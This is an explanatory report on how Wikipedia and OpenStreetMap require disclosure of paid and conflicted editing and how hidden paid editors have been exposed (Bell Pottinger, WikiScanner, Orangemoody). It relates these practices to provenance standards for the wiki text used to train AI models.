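# What enforcement of conflict-of-interest rules on open wikis teaches about protecting training data

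## What are open wikis, hidden editors and training data?

An open wiki is a website where almost anyone can edit almost any page and the software keeps every earlier version. Wikipedia, which volunteers have written since 2001, is the largest. Wikimedia Enterprise's *Wikipedia 25th Anniversary Enterprise Partners Announcement* (2026) reports that it has more than 65 million articles in over 300 languages and nearly 15 billion views a month. The Wikimedia Foundation, an American non-profit, runs the servers and sets the terms of use, while volunteers decide what goes into the articles.

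Wikipedia has so many readers that companies, politicians and celebrities have good reason to care what the articles about them say, and some of them pay people to change those articles. An editor has a conflict of interest when an outside role or relationship, such as a job or a client, gives them a stake in what a page says. Volunteers have spent two decades looking for editors who hide such a stake. AI developers now face a related problem, because they train language models on Wikipedia and much other text, and they rarely know who wrote a given passage or who paid for it.

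### How an edit becomes part of an article

Suppose an employee of a furniture company deletes a sentence about a product recall from the wiki article about the company. Automated filters check the edit before it is published and stop some obvious vandalism, but this edit is tidy, so it passes. On most pages nobody has to approve an edit beforehand, so readers see the new version within seconds.

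After each edit, the software adds a line to the page's public revision history with the time, the account name, the size of the change and any short note the editor left to explain it. Anyone can click on the line to compare the page before and after the edit. For most of Wikipedia's life, the history also showed the IP address of anyone who edited without an account. Wikimedia now shows a temporary account name instead.

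Review comes afterwards, from whoever happens to look. Some volunteers patrol a running feed of recent changes, and many keep a watchlist of pages they care about. One of them may notice that the recall is gone and revert the edit, restoring the earlier version. The employee can then argue the point on the talk page, the article's discussion page. Volunteers check new articles more closely, and a few contested pages hold back newcomers' edits until an experienced editor approves them. Everywhere else, an edit counts as accepted if nobody has undone it, which on an article that few people watch may be because nobody has read it.

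Rank does not settle arguments about content. *A Wikipedia Of Alternative Facts?* (Wilmot, 2026) describes how, in November 2025, Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales complained that the article "Gaza genocide" fell short of the site's neutrality standards and proposed a different approach on its talk page. One editor replied, "Show your homework and argue your position," and added that Wales "is just an editor". Volunteers are supposed to judge an edit by its sources and by policy, whoever made it. This works well when the editor is famous but less well when the editor is hiding an employer, because a reviewer who sees only a pseudonym and a plausible sentence may have no reason to look further.

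### Accounts, sockpuppets and sanctions

Opening an account takes a minute and requires no real name. Administrators are volunteers whom other editors have trusted with extra tools to delete pages, lock them against editing and block accounts. A block is a software restriction that stops an account from editing, while a ban is a decision that a person or firm may not edit under any name. Somebody who is banned can still open a new account, which administrators then have to find and block.

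Some people run several accounts and present them as separate people. Wikipedians call these accounts sockpuppets. One account might write a flattering article, another praise it on the talk page, and a third object when somebody proposes deleting it. Volunteers who suspect this compare the accounts' habits in the public history. If the suspicion looks sound, they can ask for help from a CheckUser, one of a small group of volunteers who may use a restricted Wikimedia tool of the same name. The tool shows the IP addresses and browser details behind an account's edits over roughly the past three months. A match suggests that two accounts have the same operator, but it does not show who is paying. In 2012 editors reported suspicious activity that pointed to some 250 accounts. They traced the edits to a firm called Wiki-PR, and administrators blocked the accounts.

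### Who counts as a hidden editor

An editor can have a conflict of interest without being paid. In December 2005 it became public that Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, had edited the article about himself. He called the changes technical corrections. They may have been, but few people can judge an article about themselves impartially.

Paid editing means contributing to a wiki in return for money or other compensation, and it can be done openly. In January 2007 the Australian software engineer Rick Jelliffe announced that Microsoft had offered him money to edit the articles on two competing document standards. He accepted, and Microsoft confirmed the offer. Disclosure was voluntary then, but since 2014 the Wikimedia Foundation's terms of use have required paid editors to name their employer, client and affiliation.

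Undisclosed paid editing is paid editing without that declaration. Bell Pottinger, then one of Britain's largest public relations firms, altered articles for its clients until a blogger and journalists exposed it in December 2011.

Institutional editing is editing by or for an organisation such as a company, government, university or museum, and it can be open or hidden. For example, a curator might correct an article about a museum's collection and name the museum, while a press officer might trim a minister's biography from an anonymous account.

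Unpaid partisans also coordinate in secret. In 2009 Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee, an elected panel that rules on the worst disputes, sanctioned members of a private mailing list who had backed one another in arguments over Eastern European history.

The line between conflict of interest and partisanship is sometimes blurred. A long fight over the articles on Scientology reached the same committee in 2008. Church members were accused of slanting the articles in the church's favour, and other editors of slanting them against it. The committee voted unanimously to block the church's IP addresses, and several of the church's critics were also banned. The church members had a tie to an organisation that they could have declared, while the critics, as far as the case shows, had only an opinion. Disclosure rules ask editors to name an employer, a client or some other connection, and a partisan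 has none to name. Partisan campaigns can distort an article just as much, but they need other remedies and are outside the scope of this report, which covers ordinary conflict of interest and paid editing, declared or undeclared.

### Two routes from a wiki to an AI model

A language model is a program that learns to predict text from a very large number of examples, called its training data. Developers measure this data in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Once training is done, the data are fixed, and what the model has learned from them is stored in billions of numbers called weights.

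Wiki text usually enters training data as a snapshot, a copy of a whole site taken on one date. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes how this was done for an open collection of only freely licensed or public-domain text. The team downloaded the official database copies of eight English-language Wikimedia sites, including Wikipedia, and converted the page markup to plain text. Software then discarded very short pages and pages that did not look like English, masked e-mail addresses and phone numbers, and removed near-duplicates, which reduced the text from 90.5 to 57.4 gigabytes. Finally, the team chose how many times the model should train on each source, setting six for the wikis. A snapshot that holds only the current version of each page omits the revision history, including the account names and the notes in which a paid editor may have declared a client.

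The other route is retrieval. When a user asks a question, a chatbot searches the web, copies passages from the pages it finds into the prompt, and composes a reply from them. The model's weights do not change. The Wikimedia Foundation distinguishes between the two routes. *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Foundation asked a federal court in New York for permission to argue that training ChatGPT's models on copied text was probably fair use under copyright law, but that fetching pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not. The brief is advocacy, and as of November 2 the judge had not decided whether to admit it.

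The routes also differ in how they recover from a bad edit. Suppose that on Tuesday a volunteer restores the sentence about the furniture recall. A chatbot that fetches the page on Wednesday gets the restored sentence, unless it relies on an outdated stored copy. A model trained on a snapshot from Monday has learned from the version without the sentence, and later edits to Wikipedia don't change its weights. Its answers from memory won't reflect the correction.

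Repair on this route requires more training, which is expensive. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soofi S, a mid-sized German–English model, took about seven weeks and roughly 253,000 processor-hours to train. Developers don't repeat that process to fix a paragraph, so the correction waits for the next model.

A correction may take even longer to reach new models because developers reuse old snapshots. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the paper on the Allen Institute for AI's open OLMo 2 models, lists its Wikipedia text as coming from Dolma 1.7, the institute's 2024 data collection. It also lists a newer copy of the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, dated September 30, 2024, so the age of the data varies by source. *SwaFlow* (2026), a study of experimental language models, uses the institute's later collection,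 Dolma 3 Mix, but the label on the English Wikipedia portion still points to Dolma 1.7. If that label is accurate, an edit that volunteers reverted years ago could still be entering new models. Retraining removes such an edit only if the developer also uses a newer copy of Wikipedia.

### How much AI developers rely on Wikipedia

Few developers publish what data they train their models on. Droste and colleagues complain that most releases include little information about training beyond a total token count. The best evidence therefore comes from open projects that list every source, and their figures vary by a factor of about two hundred.

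| Training mix | Wiki text included | Share of the mix | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 Mix | English Wikipedia | 0.04% | *SwaFlow* |
| Soofi S, main training | English Wikipedia, five passes | 0.22% | Droste and colleagues |
| Soofi S, final high-quality phase | English Wikipedia, two passes | 0.32% | Droste and colleagues |
| Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, main and final phases | Wiki text | 0.6% and 1.3% | Droste and colleagues |
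| Comma v0.1, trained on the Common Pile | Eight English Wikimedia sites, six passes | 8.6% | Kandpal and colleagues |

The bottom row is an outlier because Kandpal and colleagues left out most of the web on copyright grounds, so wikis make up a larger share of what remains. In Dolma 3 Mix, by contrast, 76% of the data comes from Common Crawl, a huge public archive of the web. The low figures are a better guide to an ordinary large model, though they probably understate the amount of wiki text a little, since other websites republish Wikipedia articles and a web archive can pick up those copies.

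The number of training passes over a source is a better sign of how much developers value it than its share of the data. Droste and colleagues say they repeat sources they consider especially valuable. They used English Wikipedia five times in main training and the best tier of ordinary web pages three times, and they dropped the middling tier.

OLMo 2 shows the same preference more strongly. Its developers finish training with a shorter stage, called mid-training, on text they consider better than average. Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks supply 3.7 billion of the roughly 833 billion tokens in the high-quality pool for that stage, less than half of one per cent. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reports that the two wikis make up 7.11% of the 50-billion-token sample the developers drew for mid-training, 3.57% of the 100-billion-token sample and 4.86% of the 300-billion-token sample, in which the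 wiki text appears four times. The same text was already in the model's main training data.

These token shares don't measure how much Wikipedia influences a model's answers. On a famous subject, Wikipedia is one source among thousands. But on a mid-sized company or a minor politician, the sort of subject that attracts hidden editors, its article may be one of very few detailed accounts in the training set. This is an inference that the table cannot confirm. Researchers test how much a small amount of text can affect a model through experiments in data poisoning, which means placing material in training data to change how a model behaves.

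Commercial contracts are a second sign of reliance. In January 2026, Wikimedia Enterprise, the Foundation's paid service for heavy users, named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as partners for the first time, alongside Google and several smaller firms. TechInformed's *Wikimedia Enterprise brings Amazon, Meta and Microsoft into paid Wikipedia data access* describes the arrangement as replacing ad hoc scraping with access under contract. Customers can download a whole language edition in a file that the service refreshes every hour, request the latest version of a single article, or subscribe to a live stream of changes. The first product suits training and the other two suit retrieval. Google has had an agreement since 2022, according to MediaPost's *Wikipedia Secures AI Deals With Amazon, Meta, Microsoft As Human Traffic Declines*, which also notes that the January announcement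 gave no financial details. Wikimedia Enterprise calls Wikipedia one of the highest-quality datasets for training language models. It has a commercial interest in saying so, but the repeat counts in the open training sets also support the claim.

OpenAI and Anthropic were not on the January list, but developers don't need a contract to use Wikipedia, because its licence lets anyone copy the text on certain conditions. Copyhype's *Will fair use undermine the open web* (2026) quotes a New York Times report from July that AI systems "hoover up its content to inform chatbots like Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT". Wilmot finds that the site's role in shaping chatbots' answers has also galvanised its critics. That role gives anyone who once paid to improve an article for its human readers another reason to do so.

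Data provenance is a record of where data came from, who made it, and how it was changed and passed on. Wikipedia publishes much of that record for every sentence and requires paid editors to name their clients, but hidden editors have worked there for years. Which of its methods for exposing and deterring them have worked, and could any serve as a provenance and disclosure standard for AI training text?

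## What do the disclosure rules require?

Until a new rule took effect on June 16, 2014, no clause in the Wikimedia terms of use dealt directly with paid editing. *With paid advocacy in its sights, the Wikimedia Foundation amends their terms* (The ed17, 2014) explains that the Foundation had to rely on a general clause against fraud and impersonation when it accused the firm Wiki-PR of breaking the terms. The ed17 is the pen name of a writer for the Signpost, Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper. The Wiki-PR affair led the Foundation to write the new rule.

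### The 2014 amendment

The rule covers any contribution for which an editor receives or expects compensation. The editor must name the employer, the client and any affiliation on their user page (the account's profile page), on the article's talk page, or in the edit summary (the note left with an edit).

The Wikimedia Foundation's *Terms of use/FAQ on paid contributions without disclosure* defines compensation to include goods and services as well as money, but lets editors keep the amount private. Somebody who edits for a public relations firm has to name both the firm and its client. The duty also covers talk pages, so a paid editor who only argues for a change must disclose too. A note such as "I work for X" is enough, so the furniture company's employee who deleted the sentence about a recall could have met the requirement by typing one into the edit summary. The deletion would still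 have broken Wikipedia's neutrality policy, because disclosure does not excuse an editor from any other rule.

The Foundation's announcement, reprinted in infoDOCKET's *Changes at Wikimedia* (2014), justified the rule by calling undisclosed paid advocacy "a black hat practice" that could threaten the trust of volunteers and readers. But the rule applies to all paid editing, not just editing that promotes someone or something.

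Some editors thought this much too broad. Andy Mabbett pointed out that it would require disclosure from a paid trainer who fixed a trainee's formatting during a class, and from a volunteer who accepted a free guidebook at a museum's editing event. Luis Villa, the Foundation's deputy general counsel, replied that the terms were not meant to catch occasional good-faith mistakes and could not cover every case in advance. The ed17 concluded that the Foundation would have to enforce the rule selectively. That seems right, so editors have to trust the Foundation's lawyers to choose sensibly which cases to pursue.

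### Museums and universities

The FAQ narrows the rule for teachers, professors and the staff of museums, libraries and archives. They need to make a disclosure only when an employer or client compensates them specifically for their edits. For example, a professor must disclose that a university is paying them to write about it on Wikipedia, but has nothing to disclose if the university pays a normal salary and merely encourages its staff to contribute.

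Museum employees also need not disclose their employer when they edit without specific instructions from the museum. A Wikipedian in Residence, someone an institution takes on to work with Wikipedia, must disclose that role when the institution pays for edits to the article about itself.

The terms of use exempt many useful contributors from disclosure, but they also allow some conflicts of interest to go undeclared. A professor who spends an evening improving the article about their university has a conflict of interest, because the university pays their salary, but the terms don't require them to declare it. The absence of a disclosure therefore doesn't show that an editor is independent, even if everybody obeys the rule. Individual wikis can set stricter rules, and some do.

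### Wikimedia Commons drops the duty

The amendment lets each Wikimedia project's community adopt its own disclosure policy, which may add to or replace the standard rule. According to the FAQ, a community that wants to replace the rule must reach consensus specifically on doing so and then add its policy to a public list.

On the day the amendment took effect, an editor called odder proposed a one-sentence alternative policy for Wikimedia Commons, the library of images and other media that Wikipedia draws on. It stated that Commons requires no disclosure of paid contributions (Wikimedia Commons, *Requests for comment/Alternative paid contribution disclosure policy*, 2014). The volunteer who closed the discussion eight days later found that approval was already clear.

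Supporters argued that the Foundation had written the rule for a problem on English Wikipedia. Commons does not require its files to be neutral, and it welcomes original work. Professional photographers and museum staff supply some of its best material, and one participant estimated that paid contributors had supplied tens of thousands of files. Many of those photographers already link to their business websites from the file descriptions, so anyone who looks can see their interest.

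The few opponents worried more about conflicts of interest in policy debates than in photographs. Sven Manguard wanted to know whether people debating copyright policy worked for organisations that stood to gain from one outcome, and recalled a company that had asked Commons to delete pictures of its competitors' products. Manguard conceded that the rule was almost unenforceable but preferred declarations from the more honest editors to none. Some supporters agreed that policy debates might need their own rule, but the sentence they adopted makes no exception for such debates.

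By February 2019, according to Wikimedia Commons' *Paid contribution disclosure policy*, three other projects had relaxed the duty to disclose: Wikispecies, the Russian Wikibooks and MediaWiki (the site about the software that runs the wikis). The French, Russian and Italian Wikipedias had also written their own policies but still required disclosure. An unlabelled paid contribution may therefore break the rules on one Wikimedia site and be acceptable on another, so anyone interpreting a missing declaration has to know which site's rules applied.

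### English Wikipedia asks for more

English Wikipedia's volunteers made their policy stricter than the terms of use. Paid editors must link from their user pages to their accounts on any website where they advertise or find editing work. Volunteers can then compare the jobs an editor has taken with the articles they have edited.

The site's conflict-of-interest guideline also strongly discourages paid editors from changing the affected articles themselves. They should instead propose changes on the talk page and send new articles to a volunteer for review before publication. The furniture company's employee would have to post a request, explain what was wrong with the sentence about the recall, and wait for someone without a stake to decide. Administrators may not use their special tools for paid work, except in a few roles such as Wikipedian in Residence.

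Jimmy Wales has often called for a "bright line" under which public relations professionals would never edit articles directly. Osman (2014), in *The Free Encyclopaedia that Anyone can Edit*, notes that Britain's Chartered Institute of Public Relations published guidance in line with this idea. Some people in the industry complained that talk-page requests took too long and that volunteers were hard to work with. Osman expected many of them to keep editing directly.

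The stricter approach has a practical weakness, because editors who declare a conflict of interest must wait in a queue that hidden editors can avoid by publishing at once. German Wikipedia instead let companies edit through accounts whose identity the site had verified.

### What changed in 2023

The Wikimedia Foundation revised its terms again after a consultation in the spring of 2023, and The Signpost (2023) reported that the new version took effect on June 7. Paid editors must now name the "intended beneficiary" of their work as well as their employer, client and affiliation. This would matter if, for example, a parent company hired an agency to improve the article about one of its subsidiaries.

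The revised terms also apply outside the wikis. Anyone who publicly advertises Wikipedia editing for compensation must list in the advertisement every Wikipedia account they have used or will use for the service. English Wikipedia had adopted a similar requirement in November 2020. Volunteers helped tighten the Foundation's wording. The first draft referred to "pay" and to "what" accounts the seller would use. An editor called HouseBlaster suggested "compensation of any kind" and "all" accounts, and the final text uses both. HouseBlaster also asked for a ban on paid editing by people who have not logged in. The final terms forbid it where it makes adequate disclosure impossible in practice.

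The Foundation kept the draft's most unusual proposal, "marketing company mediation". By using the site, editors agree that the Foundation may take a dispute over undisclosed paid editing to a mediator. The two sides meet for half a day or a full day, normally by telephone or video. If they cannot settle every point, the mediator makes a legally binding decision on the rest. The two sides split the session's costs equally, but the winner can recover its lawyers' fees and the cost of its investigation.

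On *Talk:Terms of use*, where the consultation took place, a Wikimedia Foundation lawyer said the Foundation already sent enforcement letters every week to sellers of undisclosed editing. Some complied, but if others ignored the letters, the Foundation could only sue, which was so slow and expensive that it sometimes let even the worst offenders go. Mediation was supposed to make the letters harder to ignore.

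Bilby, an editor, was unconvinced. Bilby knew of 285 sellers on the freelance marketplace Upwork and had found only one who disclosed an account. One seller had completed more than 200 Wikipedia jobs, using a new account or a bare IP address each time, and nobody knew the seller's full name or address. Mediation could not reach that person until somebody worked out who they were. An established agency with an office and a reputation is much easier to reach.

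Mediation could still produce records that a block does not, because the terms oblige the paid editor to hand over any documents showing the accounts used, the articles affected and the clients who paid. Volunteers could use them to check every page the firm had touched, and an AI developer could use them to find the same pages in an old snapshot. However, the terms do not require the Foundation to publish these records.

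### OpenStreetMap documents the whole team

The foundation behind OpenStreetMap, a map of the world that anyone can edit, adopted its Organised Editing Guidelines in 2018. The guidelines apply to coordinated editing, whether or not the editors are paid. They cover both the teams that several large technology companies employ to improve the map and the volunteers that humanitarian groups organise to map disaster areas.

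The guidelines ask an organisation to describe its activity on a public page before it starts. The page should give the purpose of the work, its tools and data sources, the accounts taking part, and a way to contact the organisers. If a team mistakes dry riverbeds in satellite pictures for roads and adds them to the map, other mappers can use the page to find the rest of the team's edits and ask the organisers to fix them.

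Wikimedia's rule requires each paid editor to make a declaration, so those of one company's staff may be spread across dozens of user pages. OpenStreetMap's guidelines ask the organisation to describe the project once. They also cover unpaid volunteers, who would have nothing to declare under Wikimedia's terms. But the guidelines are aimed at teams and would do little to expose a lone freelancer working secretly for a restaurant. Because they are only guidelines, they also depend heavily on cooperation.

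### Can readers find a disclosure?

Readers normally can't tell from a Wikipedia article that a paid editor has worked on it. The terms allow a declaration in three places, all outside the article's text, so a reader has to open another page to find it.

In May 2012, two years before the amendment, the higher regional court in Munich confirmed a ruling against a company that had edited Wikipedia articles to influence customers, according to Wikipedia's article on conflict-of-interest editing. The court treated the edits as undeclared commercial practice under Germany's law against unfair competition.

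The company, which competed in the frankincense market, argued that it had disclosed its interest on the article's talk page. According to an earlier Signpost report, quoted by a reader called Andreas in the comments under The ed17's article, the court rejected this argument because the average consumer does not read talk pages. The court did not distinguish between good and bad edits, and it based its judgment on a consumer-protection directive that applies throughout the European Union. The same reasoning seems to apply to disclosures on user pages and in edit summaries, which are no easier for ordinary readers to find.

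One commenter, Andreas, wanted a dollar sign or similar symbol on the article itself, as newspapers print the word "Advertisement" above paid material. Another commenter, Smallbones, thought that too weak and cited the US Federal Trade Commission, whose guidance asks advertisers to put a disclosure where consumers are likely to notice it. Smallbones concluded that a clear enough notice was impossible on Wikipedia, so companies should not make such edits. A third commenter replied that this was the opinion of one German regional court and that readers did not want clutter.

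The Foundation's FAQ supports nearly the same conclusion as Smallbones's. Under the FAQ, if a country's law requires a notice in the article and a wiki's rules forbid one, the wiki's rules prevail and the edit is prohibited. Combined with the Munich judgment, this would leave a company in Germany with no permitted way to promote its products by editing an article. The terms of use alone don't reveal this, since they present a note on the talk page as sufficient.

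A snapshot of article text omits the declaration as well, even when a paid editor has followed the rules perfectly.

### Why volunteers rejected a ban

In November 2013, a few months before the amendment, English Wikipedia's volunteers voted on three proposals to ban or limit paid editing. All three failed. Osman analysed 573 posts by 300 people in these debates, sorting them by position and then by the reasons given.

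The most common objection was that Wikipedia already had the policies it needed. If volunteers enforced the rules on neutrality and on which subjects deserve an article, they would remove bad paid work along with other bad work. Some thought a ban would be impossible to enforce and would waste the time of already overworked volunteers. One asked, "Dishonest paid editors will do it anyway, so why punish the honest ones?" Others appealed to the site's slogan, "the encyclopedia that anyone can edit", or to the practice of judging content rather than contributors.

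Supporters replied that every other major non-profit had a written policy on financial conflicts of interest, and that Wikipedia owed the public one too. A few thought the encyclopaedia itself was at risk, and one wrote of "a tsunami of commercialism". Participants also disagreed about what they were banning, since "paid editing" could mean a museum employee updating a page about an artefact or a publicist polishing a client's biography.

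Osman concludes that the volunteers had come to value openness more than freedom from commerce. In 2002, by contrast, many Spanish-language contributors left because of a suggestion that Wikipedia might carry advertising. The comparison is rather loose, because it compares a Spanish-language community with an English-language one, and advertising with editing. Osman also says that the sample shows a reaction to one scandal and does not represent all of Wikipedia's editors.

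A reviewer who judged only the content would probably miss the deleted sentence about the recall, but knowing that the furniture company employs the editor gives the reviewer a reason to check. The argument that a ban would drive honest editors into hiding is stronger than the argument for judging content alone, and it supports a rule that lets those editors work openly.

Many volunteers seem to have drawn that distinction. In the Foundation's consultation, which closed in March 2014, 1,103 participants supported required disclosure and 286 opposed it, according to the count Smallbones gave in the Signpost debate. The editor PierreSelim objected that the voters did not represent all the Wikimedia communities and that the amendment was really made for English Wikipedia. The lopsided vote on Commons three months later suggests that the objection had some merit.

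### The risk to anonymous editors

Disclosure can also endanger people who have good reasons to edit under a pseudonym. During the Commons debate, John Vandenberg warned that applying the amendment properly outside the largest Wikipedias would create unmanageable work and invite harassment. In the Signpost discussion, an editor called llywrch said that they worked as a contractor for a well-known technology company but could not name it because of a confidentiality agreement. Others replied that llywrch had nothing to declare because the company was not paying for the edits.

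The terms of use don't require anyone to give a real name, and they require no disclosure from unpaid volunteers. A paid editor who names a large employer reveals fairly little, but one who names a three-person firm reveals much more. A freelancer who links a Wikipedia account to a marketplace profile may reveal a name and a photograph. English Wikipedia's policy and the 2023 terms therefore make sellers of editing services give up far more privacy than the 2014 rule did.

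Unpaid editors face a different danger, that someone will wrongly suspect them and investigate them. To limit this, the FAQ tells volunteers to warn people before blocking them and notes that English Wikipedia's harassment policy forbids users to publish one another's personal information. A volunteer who finds a suspect's employer on a networking site therefore cannot simply post the link.

Those limits apply to Wikipedia's users but not to governments. On August 27, 2025, the House Oversight Committee (2025) wrote to the Wikimedia Foundation about organised efforts to bias Wikipedia articles. The letter's signers, Republicans James Comer, the committee's chairman, and Nancy Mace, a subcommittee chairwoman, cited a report on pro-Kremlin manipulation of Wikipedia and other outlets that developers use to train AI chatbots. They asked for the names, IP addresses, registration dates and activity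 logs of editors whom the Arbitration Committee had acted against since January 2023.

Techdirt's *House Republicans Want To Doxx Wikipedia Editors Over Bogus ‘Bias’ Complaints* (2025) called the request an attempt to expose private people and argued that the Constitution gives Congress no authority to investigate a website's editorial decisions. Common Dreams linked it to a longer effort by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, to unmask Wikipedia's editors. But Larry Sanger, who founded Wikipedia with Wales and has become one of its harshest critics, welcomed an inquiry into whether governments were paying for biased editing (*On the cybersecurity subcommittee’s Wikipedia investigation*, 2025). A Wikimedia Foundation spokesperson said it was reviewing the request and welcomed the chance to answer the committee's questions.

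Disclosure rules are supposed to answer Sanger's question about government money, but the committee requested much more in its letter. The request covered editors sanctioned by Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee, which punishes rudeness and edit wars as well as hidden interests, so it included many editors whom nobody had accused of taking money. The committee also requested technical data that volunteers use to catch sockpuppets, which no disclosure rule requires editors to publish. CheckUser data is kept for only three months, so much of the older data had probably gone by the time the letter arrived. A wiki that kept such records longer could catch more hidden editors, but it would also have more data to hand over.

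## How have hidden paid editors been found?

A paid editor who ignores the disclosure rules leaves no declaration to check, so investigators have to rely on other evidence. They have used the network address behind an edit, habits shared by a group of accounts, patterns visible only by comparing many language editions and, at OpenStreetMap, a membership list. Such evidence can tie an edit to a building, or several accounts to one operator, but it seldom shows that anyone paid for the work. To establish payment, investigators have usually needed an admission or a customer willing to talk.

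### Network addresses

An IP address is the number that a device or an office network uses on the internet. Regional registries hand out these numbers in blocks and publish the names of the organisations that hold them. Wikipedia's page histories used to show the IP address for each edit made without logging in, so anyone could look up which organisation held it. Suppose the furniture company's employee had deleted the sentence about the recall without logging in. The address would have led to the company if the employee was at head office, but only to a broadband provider if the employee was at home.

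On January 27, 2006, a Massachusetts newspaper, the Lowell Sun, reported that Congressman Marty Meehan's office had replaced the text of his Wikipedia article with a biography written by his staff. His chief of staff said he had authorised an intern to do it the previous July. Wikipedia's volunteers then searched for other edits from IP addresses belonging to the House of Representatives and the Senate, and found more than a thousand. They judged most to be in good faith, but a minority were improper. For example, staff of Joe Biden, then a senator, had removed or softened descriptions of alleged plagiarism. His spokesman defended the changes, saying they made the article "more fair and accurate".

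In the summer of 2006, the office of Congressman Gil Gutknecht tried twice to replace a 128-word passage in his Wikipedia article with 315 words from his official biography. Most of the passage was about his promise to serve no more than twelve years. The first attempt came from an account called Gutknecht01, which made the connection obvious, and the account received a notice about Wikipedia's policies on editing articles about oneself. Three weeks later the office tried again from a congressional IP address without using the account. This attempt was harder to connect with Gutknecht because many offices share the congressional network.

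In 2007 the American programmer Virgil Griffith automated this kind of search with a tool called WikiScanner. He extracted the edits that people had made without logging in, matched each IP address with the organisation that held it, and put the results into a database that users could search by company name. Wired reported in August that the database covered 34.4 million edits. One of them, made in November 2005 from an address at the offices of Diebold, a maker of voting machines, deleted 15 paragraphs from the article about the company, including criticism of its machines.

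Most of the edits WikiScanner found were minor or harmless, but reporters around the world used it to find embarrassing ones from the networks of the CIA, the Vatican, ExxonMobil and both main British political parties. Wikipedia's spokespeople welcomed the tool. It could trace only edits by people who had not logged in, so anyone could avoid it by opening an account.

An IP address identifies a network, not a person. Hundreds of employees and visitors on the guest wifi may share one office address. The address also can't show whether a manager ordered an edit or an employee made it on their own initiative. In 2018, someone using a congressional address posted senators' personal information in their Wikipedia articles. The person responsible was a former Senate aide whose office had already fired him.

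Conversely, one person can appear under many addresses. Wikipedia's page on IP users explains that internet providers often reassign addresses, so a returning editor may look like a newcomer. Other editors deliberately hide behind a proxy, a computer that passes on their traffic and shows its own address in place of theirs. When an office admits to an edit, as Meehan's did, the admission shows who was responsible, which the address alone cannot. In 2007 the press secretary of another congressman, David Davis, at first denied using a congressional computer to delete material about Davis, then admitted it in a second interview.

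Public relations firms usually worked through registered accounts, whose IP addresses only CheckUsers could see. Bell Pottinger was exposed partly by its own sales talk. Its executives told undercover reporters from Britain's Bureau of Investigative Journalism, who were posing as agents of the government of Uzbekistan, that the firm had a team to "sort" negative Wikipedia coverage. The Bureau, The Independent and the blogger Tim Ireland connected accounts with the firm in December 2011, and Wikipedia suspended at least ten. The executives' remarks showed that the firm sold this service, and the accounts showed which articles it had edited. A month later, a British member of parliament caught another firm, Portland Communications, editing for a client.

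### What temporary accounts have changed

English Wikipedia stopped showing the IP addresses of people who edit without logging in on November 4, 2025. Bri, Soni and Oltrepier (2025) reported in *Temporary accounts go live and WMF board member self-suspends* that more than a thousand other wikis had already switched to temporary accounts, which have names like "~2025-01234-78". The change protects people who could be persecuted for what they write. The House committee had requested editors' IP addresses ten weeks earlier, which shows why some editors might want that protection.

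According to The Signpost (2025), administrators can still see the addresses, and so can volunteers who hold a new "temporary account IP viewer" right. The Wikimedia Foundation counted about 780 people on English Wikipedia with this access. They can also list every edit that temporary accounts have made from one address or a range of addresses, according to Wikipedia's page on temporary accounts. A volunteer with the right can therefore still run a search like the 2006 one of congressional edits, but only on edits from about the last 90 days, which is how long Wikimedia keeps the addresses.

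People outside that group have lost much more. Griffith was not a Wikipedia official and did not need permission to build his tool. Ed Summers did not need permission either for @congressedits, an automated Twitter account he ran from 2014 to 2018 that announced each anonymous edit from Congress. Nobody could build either tool today from the public record of new edits. A journalist who suspects a government department would have to persuade one of the 780 to investigate, and that person must follow rules on how to use what they find. *Wikipedia clarifies rules for accessing and disclosing temporary account IP addresses* (Sifaoui, 2025) describes a December 2025 revision that allows the addresses to be used only to investigate and act on vandalism, spam, harassment and other breaches of policy, and that tightened the safeguards on disclosing them.

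Before the change reached the largest wikis, the Wikimedia Foundation studied whether losing IP addresses would seriously harm volunteers' work against abuse. In early trials, it found that blocks of IP addresses had made up between a quarter and half of all blocks on several wikis. After the change, the share fell below one eighth on most of them, because administrators blocked the temporary accounts instead. Blocks of registered users did not change. These figures suggest that administrators adapted, but we can learn little from them about hidden paid editors, because a count of blocks leaves out editors nobody suspected. The Foundation has also planned a survey on whether patrolling has become harder, as some volunteers have complained.

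The change probably matters little for catching professionals, who mostly register accounts or use proxies anyway. It matters more for institutional editing, where outsiders used to catch careless staff editing from the office.

### Shared habits and CheckUser: Orangemoody

In 2015 volunteers on English Wikipedia uncovered a group that was selling articles to small businesses and minor celebrities. They named the case Orangemoody after the first account they identified. An account of the scheme in The Next Web's *Wikipedia* (2015) makes it possible to follow a typical victim through it:

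1. A business submits a draft article about itself. A volunteer declines it, usually because the draft is too promotional or the business is not notable enough, meaning that too few independent sources have written about it.
2. A sockpuppet takes over the text and improves it until it has a chance of passing review.
3. Somebody contacts the business outside Wikipedia and offers to publish the article for a fee. This person usually claims to be an experienced editor or an administrator, and often borrows a real one's name.
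4. The business pays and the article goes live. Often another sockpuppet marks it as reviewed, the label that volunteers use for new pages they have checked.
5. Some time later the business hears that it must pay a monthly fee, $30 in some confirmed cases, to keep the article safe from vandalism and deletion.

The group used Wikipedia's quality control to find customers. Declined drafts are public, so the group could see who wanted an article and had just failed to get one. Its members may also have contributed to the demand by helping to delete some of the articles.

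The accounts' edits were similar enough that volunteers suspected a single group. CheckUser could then test that suspicion. Combining the two methods helps because strangers may edit alike after learning from the same guide, or share an IP address because they work in the same office. After about two months of work, administrators blocked 381 accounts and deleted 210 articles. Volunteers found the articles generally promotional, and many also contained skewed or unattributed material or possible copyright violations.

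Evidence that money had changed hands came from the customers, since neither method could show it. The Signpost's *Orangemoody sockpuppet case sparks widespread coverage* (2015) credits The Independent with tracking down several of those affected, including a holiday company, an online toy shop, a stunt double and a former Britain's Got Talent contestant. The manager of the holiday company told the BBC that he had tried to create a page for the business that June. When the story broke, investigators still did not know who was behind the accounts, according to The Independent's *Wikipedia rocked by 'rogue editors' blackmail scam targeting small businesses and celebrities*.

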